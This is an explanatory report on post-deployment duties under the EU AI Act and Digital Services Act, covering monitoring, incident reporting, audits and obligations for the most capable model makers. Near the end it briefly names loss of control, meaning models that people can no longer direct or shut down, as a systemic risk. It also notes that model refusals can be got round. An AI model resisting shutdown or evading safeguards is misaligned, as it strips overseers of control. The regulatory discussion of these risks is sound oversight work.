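# The EU AI Act and Digital Services Act after deployment: continuing risk assessment, accountability to users, and participatory audits

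## What do the two laws cover, and whom do they bind?

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are the European Union's main laws on artificial intelligence and on online platforms. Both are regulations, so they bind companies directly in all 27 member states. The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers platforms, search engines and other intermediaries, meaning services that carry, store or index what other people publish. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems and the general-purpose models on which many of them are built. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the Act and postponed its most demanding rules.

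Both laws require some companies to keep looking for harm after the public starts using a product. Both also give people some information about the systems that affect them and some ways to object. The extent of these duties and rights depends on the company, the system and the date.

### Duties that grow with risk, duties that grow with size

The AI Act works much like the EU's rules on toys or medical devices. A manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it, and must show more if the product is more dangerous. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A system's class depends mostly on its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

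The Act bans some practices outright, such as scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. High-risk systems are the next tier, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can fall into it. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that already need a check by an outside body under EU product law. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, credit and policing. Chatbots and systems that generate images or text are subject to lighter disclosure duties. For most other AI systems, the Act imposes little beyond a general duty on companies to support AI literacy among their staff.

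The AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

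A small difference in what a tool does can change its risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a tool that writes job descriptions. The tool is not high-risk if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and it only writes them up, but it is high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself or goes on to judge CVs against the description it wrote.

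A company's duties under the DSA depend on what kind of service it runs and how many people use it. According to a European Commission report, all intermediaries have basic duties, hosting services, which store what users upload, have more, online platforms have more still, and very large platforms and search engines have the most. "Very large" means at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026). The Commission must also designate a service as very large before the top layer of duties applies.

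On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's list had 28 designated services, of which 25 were platforms and three were search engines. YouTube reported 416.6 million monthly users, while LinkedIn only just qualified with 45.2 million logged-in users. The adult site Stripchat left the list in 2025 because its audience was below the threshold, and its extra duties ended four months later. Because the test is size, Wikipedia is in the same class as the discount marketplace Temu, and Google Maps is in the same class as TikTok. Every listed service must assess "systemic risk", which under the DSA means a society-wide risk from a very large service. The AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

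### One job application, four roles

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it. The software company is the provider because it developed the tool and put it on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the tool professionally. The applicant is an affected person because the tool helps the chain make a decision about them, though they may never learn that the tool exists. A user is a member of the public who uses a service for private purposes, as the applicant does when looking for vacancies on LinkedIn.

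A supermarket that builds its own AI tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The AI Act binds providers anywhere in the world who sell into the EU, and it also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. It excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and it places no deployer's duties on people using AI in their private lives.

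The supermarket's tool is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission reasons in its draft that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that recruiters have more power and information than candidates. Its example is a tool that sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit" and names a top five. The recruiter can override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its scores remain a primary input to the decision. Software that only displays an unaltered employment history may not be high-risk.

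### The check before release and the duty afterwards

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must demonstrate through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment describes the system at one moment. Under the continuing duty of post-market monitoring, the provider collects and reviews experience from actual use to notice when something needs correcting.

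The CV tool shows why the first check becomes outdated. Its provider may have tested it on applications for office jobs in Germany, and a year later a Portuguese chain is using it to hire warehouse staff, whose CVs look quite different. A manager may find that the tool also ranks current employees and use it to decide whom to lay off. The Act's term for this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means a use outside the intended purpose that one could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. An update may also shift the scores overnight. Such a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose.

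The tool can also create a feedback loop. Suppose the supermarket hires the people the tool ranks highly, and the provider trains the next version on the supermarket's hiring records. The tool's early mistakes then enter its training data as examples of good hires. The European Parliament and Council addressed this kind of loop in a new article on correcting bias, which specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

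The DSA requires no comparable check before launch, so a platform can open to the public without showing a regulator that it is safe. The heaviest duties, a yearly risk assessment and outside audit, apply only once the platform is very large. Recurring checks suit services of this kind. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Eyes on the Ranker* that a search engine's harms may build up over time as its ranking repeatedly favours the same sources. A single test of one results page could easily miss that.

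### Accountability and audits

Accountability to users consists of four things a person may receive: notice that a system is in use, an explanation of the reasons for what it did, a way to complain to someone who must deal with the complaint, and redress. Redress means putting the matter right, for instance by reversing a decision, restoring a deleted post or paying compensation.

A person can easily have one of these without the others. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but this provides only notice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, runs an online tool through which anyone can report a suspected breach by a provider under its supervision. An explanation is harder to get. Article 86 of the Act grants one to people subject to certain decisions based on a high-risk system, but the Commission concedes in slides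 included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that the article has no practical effect while the high-risk rules are on hold. Until those rules start, no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody owes the explanation. The slides discuss the proposed omnibus, but the reasoning also holds for the final text.

An audit is a systematic assessment of a system against some standard. In an internal audit, the company's own staff conduct the assessment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines an independent audit as one conducted by an outsider who can reach a conclusion without pressure from those who develop, operate, fund or manage the system. The DSA requires its yearly audit to be independent, but the audited service pays for it. Rezk and colleagues argue that platforms have a reason to shop for the auditor with the most convenient benchmarks,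 because expert auditors have discretion wherever a rule is ambiguous. In a user-led audit, the people who use a service decide what to test and do the testing themselves, often without the company's help.

A participatory audit evaluates a system against standards set by the people it affects, and is carried out with or by them. Who sets the standards matters more than who employs the auditor, so a company can run one in-house or a charity can run one from outside, before or after release. An expert auditing the CV tool might compare the scores of equally qualified men and women, while applicants might care more about how it scores someone who spent three years looking after a parent.

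Involving ordinary users may be worthwhile, since *WeAudit* (2025) cites several studies in which they found harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors had missed. But the practice is uncommon. In the survey behind *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 28% of participants acknowledged that their AI system affects the general public, and 4% said they involved the public in its development. Similarly, 32% acknowledged that their system affects people who don't use it, and 11% said they involved those people.

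### What applies on 6 December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the last main milestone on 2 August 2028. A few lesser milestones follow, the last of them at the end of 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts or falls due | Applies on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2024 | DSA in full, for all intermediaries | Yes |
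| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: definitions, first bans, AI literacy | Yes |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for providers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: transparency rules; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the rules on general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Yes |
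| End of December 2026 | DSA: top-layer duties for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox | No |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state | No |
| 2 September 2027 | AI Act: Commission guidance and template for post-market monitoring plans | No |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | No |
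| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | No |
| 2 August 2030 | AI Act: compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | No |
| 31 December 2030 | AI Act: compliance by AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems | No |

The date for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox comes from PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, which reported their designation on 31 August.

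The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In the recitals to the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and keeping the old dates would have raised costs without justification. But the standards are voluntary and providers can comply without them, as the Commission points out in its slides in the Council of the EU paper, which weakens the case for waiting. The Commission had first proposed letting the rules start early once standards and guidance were available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

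Even then, many systems will remain outside the Act. Under Article 111, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bans apply to it regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the provider of the supermarket's CV tool launches it in November 2027, the tool could stay on sale indefinitely in the same design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, although the law is meant to keep systems under review.

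### Who enforces the rules, and what a breach can cost

National market surveillance authorities, at least one in each member state, generally enforce the rules for AI systems. They can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, as the European Commission explains. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, such as critical infrastructure, the omnibus also gives it sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI inside very large platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If a small firm built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the firm. In both cases, the national authority would supervise the supermarket using the tool.

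The Commission estimated in its slides that the wider remit would require 53 extra full-time staff, compared with 117 across the member states if the work had stayed at national level. The rest of the system depends on national governments, and the postponement happened partly because their authorities were late.

Under the DSA, the Commission designates the very large services and enforces their special duties. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that oversees the other services established there. The load is uneven across countries, with 17 of the 28 designated services having Ireland's coordinator as their national contact.

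The AI Act sets its highest fines for banned practices, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. For large companies the limit is whichever figure is higher, and for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. The DSA's limit is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to a Commission statement quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*. By early November 2026 the Commission had fined three services under the DSA: X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

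## What must be checked once a high-risk AI system is in use?

The provider of a high-risk AI system must keep collecting evidence about it for as long as people use it, and must correct the system when the evidence shows a problem. Deployers must also watch for problems and report them. If a correction is large enough, the provider must repeat its pre-release assessment.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools, so this example is set in 2028. A software company has launched a new CV-screening tool, and a supermarket chain uses it to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Applicants who spent several years at home with a child rarely rank near the top.

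### Risk management after release

Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management system throughout the tool's life. The company lists the risks it knows of or could foresee, judges how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It must then add any risks that appear in data from actual use. For example, the company may have compared the scores of equally qualified men and women before release and found no gap. If few of the test CVs contained a career break, that test could not have caught a problem with how the tool scores such CVs.

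The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better technical information. If the chain interviews only five people out of 400, each ranking error harms applicants more, but the provider can do little about that beyond giving a warning. The provider must also judge the remaining risk "acceptable", and the Act sets no numerical threshold, so two providers with the same evidence could reach different conclusions.

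The data from actual use comes from post-market monitoring under Article 72. The company must actively and systematically collect information on the tool's performance, from deployers or other sources, and use it to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements. It must describe how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can demand. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

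The Act leaves the choice of measurements to the provider. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the legal requirements into a catalogue of specific checks. These are divided into "controls", such as confirming that a human can override the system, and "tests" of how it behaves. One test, drift detection, looks for changes in the incoming data and examines how they affect the system. For the CV tool, it would reveal that warehouse applicants' CVs look little like the office workers' CVs in the original tests. The company also has to compare results between groups, because drift detection would not show that the tool treats carers unfairly.

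Such comparisons can require sensitive data, since checking for ethnic bias requires some information about ethnicity. The AI omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive data to find and correct bias, and extends that permission to deployers. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access, delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and keep it from "other parties". That last condition could be awkward in practice, because the supermarket is in contact with the applicants while the software company can repair the tool. Under the article's wording, the supermarket could not simply send the company its applicants' ethnicity data.

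Even perfect data sharing would leave another gap, because the chain learns how well the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If the tool wrongly ranks carers low, few of them are hired, so the records contain little evidence that they would have done the job well. The company could ask its customers to interview a random sample of low-ranked applicants, but the Act does not require this.

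### Logs and the employer's duty to monitor

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act specifies minimum log contents, such as the database searched, only for remote biometric identification systems. For a CV-screening tool, useful entries would include the software version, the score and whether the recruiter followed the ranking.

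Under Articles 19 and 26, whichever party controls the logs must keep them for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the tool runs on the software company's servers, most of the logs will be there. Six months is short for recruitment, because a chain that hires most of its temporary staff before Christmas could delete one year's logs long before the next hiring round and have no earlier logs to compare with the new ones.

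Under Article 26, the supermarket itself must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, and monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions". The monitoring duty therefore depends heavily on what the software company wrote. If the instructions require recruiters to compare ranks across groups every quarter, the supermarket must do so, but the duty is much less demanding if they only advise recruiters to look out for odd results.

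Suppose a recruiter notices the missing carers. If the chain has reason to think that the tool may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the tool. The chain does not need proof of a risk, which here means harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the tool's purpose.

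But there are reasons to doubt that many employers will report problems. A chain that fills 40 warehouse jobs a year has too few cases to tell a pattern from chance, while the software company may have hundreds of customers. An employer that reports discrimination by its own recruitment tool also gives evidence to applicants who might sue it. And if the employer suspends the tool, its recruiters have to read 400 CVs themselves.

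### Corrections, and updates that need a new assessment

Once the company has reason to believe the tool breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately repair the tool, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it. The company must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers, so other employers should hear about a fault that the supermarket found. If the tool presents a risk in the sense above, the company must also inform the authorities and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

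If a repair or other change substantially modifies the system, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will use the modified version. A modification is substantial if it is unplanned and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Systems that keep learning after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider set out in advance and documented.

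| Change to the CV tool | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining within limits set out in the original assessment | No | The company planned it |
| New layout for the results page, with the same scores and information | Probably not | It leaves compliance unaffected |
| Unplanned switch to another language model, which reorders applicants | Probably | It may affect accuracy and bias |
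| Unplanned new function that recommends whom to dismiss | Yes | It alters the tool's purpose |
| Unplanned correction to the scoring of career breaks | Arguable | It affects compliance, though for the better |

The last row matters because the definition covers changes that "affect" compliance and isn't limited to changes for the worse. A company could avoid the problem by describing in its first assessment the kinds of bias correction it expects to make and how it will test them.

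A new assessment is less onerous for this tool than it sounds, because the recruitment software company does it itself, checking its quality management and technical documentation against the Act. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body. So the people who missed the problem the first time may well also approve the repair.

If the supermarket substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it on its own hiring records, the supermarket becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The AI omnibus specified that the original company must then supply technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. If the original company fails to do so, it can now be fined under the Act.

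### Reporting serious incidents

Some failures must reach a regulator quickly. The amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
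- serious harm to property or the environment

The CV tool would most likely fall under the third. Women take more career breaks to raise children than men do, so a tool that marks applicants down for these breaks may breach the EU's rules against sex discrimination at work. The tool could still count as a cause when a recruiter makes the decision to reject someone, because the definition includes indirect effects.

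The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. Under the general rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A discriminatory CV tool on sale in five countries could come under the two-day limit.

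If the deployer learns of the incident first, the 15-day reporting deadline can start then. The supermarket must immediately inform the software company, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the supermarket waits a week, the company may lose about half its time to report. The company can send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later. It must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system, for example by retraining it, in a way that could hamper a later inquiry into the causes.

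The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the copy of Article 73 published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Under the AI omnibus, an equality body that wants documents about the tool asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Bodies that can demand documents directly under other laws keep that power.

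The omnibus also created a second reporting route. If the same company made both the CV tool and the model it runs on, the company reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The Act's list of duties that carry fines omits Articles 72 and 73, so national law sets the penalty for failing to monitor or report. But for companies that report to the AI Office, the omnibus allows the Office to impose the Act's fines for a breach of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. Two companies that conceal similar incidents with similar tools could therefore face quite different penalties if only one of them also made the model.

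The hardest question is when discrimination counts as a serious incident. The definition includes no minimum number of victims. But in draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports only for infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft's examples include discriminatory recruitment AI and credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions.

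Without a threshold of this kind, authorities could receive a report for every disputed rejection letter. But the threshold also makes detection harder. An applicant sees only their own rejection, and the supermarket sees only its own vacancies. Only the software company can see the pattern across all its customers, and it has the most to lose from reporting it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that reporting is intended as an "early warning system", but a report made only after large-scale harm gives little early warning. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also questions how different people can uniformly judge the threshold of seriousness on which the whole procedure depends.

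The AI Act narrows its incident-reporting duty where another EU law already imposes an equivalent one. A&O Shearman gives the example of an electricity supplier whose AI system manages the power supply. The supplier must report disruptions within 24 hours under the law on critical infrastructure. It must report separately under the AI Act only if fundamental rights are breached, for instance if the system discriminates against low-income areas.

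### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before first using them. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover AI in critical infrastructure. The supermarket does not need an assessment for its CV tool, even with 50,000 employees, but a town council using the same tool to hire gardeners would.

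The council's assessment has to describe:

- how the council will use the tool in its hiring process
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- which specific harms those groups may suffer
- how staff will oversee the tool
- what the council will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

This is more specific than anything the software company could write. The company knows how the tool scores a career break in general, but not that most applicants for the council's part-time posts are parents returning to work. But the article does not require the council to ask those applicants anything.

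The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority and enter a summary in the EU's database of high-risk systems. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The Act sets no fixed date for review, but the council must update the assessment if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed or gone out of date. A new version of the tool would not automatically trigger an update, even if the changes were large enough for the company to repeat its conformity assessment. The council would have to notice that the risks had changed, and it would depend on information from the company to do so.

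The AI omnibus kept the assessment but reduced the paperwork. Many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The original Act required its own assessment to "complement" the data protection assessment. The amended article lets deployers refer to or copy in the relevant sections of the data protection assessment. The AI Office must write a questionnaire template that allows such references where relevant, but the omnibus sets no deadline.

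The two assessments overlap because both consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, but a data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data. A council could therefore describe its security measures and retention periods thoroughly and still have nothing to reuse in the section on harm to returning parents.

### Looser rules for plans, and an exemption for older systems

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk rules were due to start. The omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the new start date for recruitment tools. The lawmakers argue in the recitals that companies need flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) presents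 this and other changes as a way to cut compliance costs "without materially altering the underlying safety obligations".

This is fair as far as the wording goes, because a provider must still have a plan and carry it out. But the plans may become harder to compare. With a common form, an authority could compare the plans of ten recruitment software companies to see which of them never check for differences in results between men and women. If each company chooses its own headings and measures, the authority has to work that out plan by plan, and authorities are already short of staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act in November 2026.

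The omnibus also relaxed some duties for smaller companies and for AI in regulated products. Any small or medium-sized provider without partner or linked companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which previously only firms with fewer than ten employees could do. For products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit the duties on risk management, logs and corrective action where sector law gives equal protection, but it cannot limit those in Articles 72 and 73. The omnibus takes machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, into machinery law by August 2028.

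According to the recitals, the exemption for systems already on the market covers a "type and model", not just individual copies, so a single lawful sale before the start date keeps later sales of the same design outside the rules. Lawmakers say they wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules.

The original Act's recitals treat the significant design change that ends the exemption as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is hard to apply to older tools, because the test for a substantial modification refers back to the first conformity assessment, which an exempt tool never had. The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave faults unfixed, since redesigning a tool to stop it ranking carers unfairly could bring it under the full Act. Discrimination law still applies to the employer, but enforcement usually depends on a rejected applicant who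 suspects discrimination and can afford to bring a claim.

### Have Articles 72 and 73 applied since August 2026?

The postponement left a legal puzzle because it does not cover all the duties that apply once a high-risk system is in use. The amended Article 113 delays Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 9, 12, 19, 20, 26 and 27. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in Chapter IX. They have no start date of their own, so they apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the omnibus did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

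Some reference works take this literally. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* also treats both articles as applicable from that date to AI in products such as medical devices. On this view, the omnibus brought the duties forward for these products while postponing nearly all the related rules. The original Article 113 had delayed the classification rule for such products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the amended text has no equivalent phrase.

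The two articles formally apply, but in practice they almost certainly bind nobody yet. Both address providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The Commission used the same reasoning when it conceded that the right to an explanation has no practical effect for now. Article 72 also requires providers to check continuing compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which do not apply either.

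The exemption for older systems supports this reading. Article 111 exempts operators of earlier high-risk systems from all of "this Regulation" except the bans, not just from the postponed chapter. Every CV tool now on sale is an earlier system. Its provider has no monitoring or reporting duty under the Act today, and will have none in 2028 if the design stays the same. It would be odd for lawmakers to exempt these providers in 2028 but bind them in 2026.

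A court could still disagree, and a cautious maker of medical AI might keep a monitoring plan. The lawmakers could have avoided the doubt by adding the two articles to the list of postponed provisions. Meanwhile, employers and software companies must still follow data protection and discrimination law, and Article 4a already permits them to process sensitive data to look for bias. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties concerning incidents, and these already apply.

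### Guidance and standards

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Lawyers expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Commission had still not published it in late July 2026, as noted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. So the large-scale threshold for discrimination is only a proposal, and the Commission could still lower or drop it.

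The same review found that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain AI systems. Only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of a single point of contact. A provider trying to report an incident that summer might have struggled to find the right authority.

Technical standards are further along, though progress is uneven. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission then reviews each one against the Act. If the Commission approves a standard, it lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect for this purpose on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC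 standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a provider to have procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reports, among other things. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything", because a company can have excellent procedures and a CV tool that still ranks carers at the bottom of the list.

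The standards that most directly cover the checks are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft out for comment in May 2026. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, entered the same stage on 28 May and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. The quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, the logging standard would be ready for use around September 2027, leaving software companies roughly three months to adapt their tools.

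To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that certain delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional procedure, in which the drafting committee deals with any comments in the next version. A sound objection to how a standard treats bias, for example, might not be addressed until after companies have started to rely on the first edition.

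## What must makers of the most capable general-purpose models keep watching?

The makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to monitor their models, while software companies are still waiting for standards on high-risk systems. The model makers' duties started on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. In practice, no other part of the AI Act currently requires a company to keep assessing risks while people use its product. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

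### How a model enters the top class

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the leading models improve. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify other models as having systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

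Article 55 then gives the maker four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

The article sets no timetable, except that incidents must be reported "without undue delay". The detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter expands the four duties into ten commitments.

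### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Article 55 binds companies with qualifying models whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can show that it complies by following the Code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A company that hasn't signed has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could keep every commitment and still breach the Act.

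### Which risks, and who decides what is acceptable

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

It must also look for other risks, and the Code mentions discrimination, privacy and public mental health as areas to consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose the CV tool runs on one of these models and ranks carers low. A much weaker model could make the same mistake, so the maker could reasonably leave that risk out of the assessment.

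For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable risk levels in advance, based mainly on what the model can do. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then reassess the risk. The company therefore decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, much as the provider of a high-risk system judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

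Post-market monitoring should show whether that judgement still holds once people are using the model. The Code lists 11 example methods, such as collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find faults, and watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. The company must take the list into account but does not have to use any particular method. If it also runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model inside them too.

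### When the company must assess the model again

Signatories must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model, and another when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a date or a widening of access.

The Code's examples include new tools or training that change what the model can do, changes in how people use it, and evidence that earlier tests were misleading. They also include a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model", so a break-in by one company's agents could oblige its competitors to reassess their own models.

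The company records its reasoning in a model report for the AI Office. If it changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it must do so within "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

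The AI Office does not approve models before release. It normally receives the report by release day. But a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has read the full evidence that it is safe.

### Outside evaluators

After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need this last version because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it if someone gets round the refusal.

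An evaluator must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

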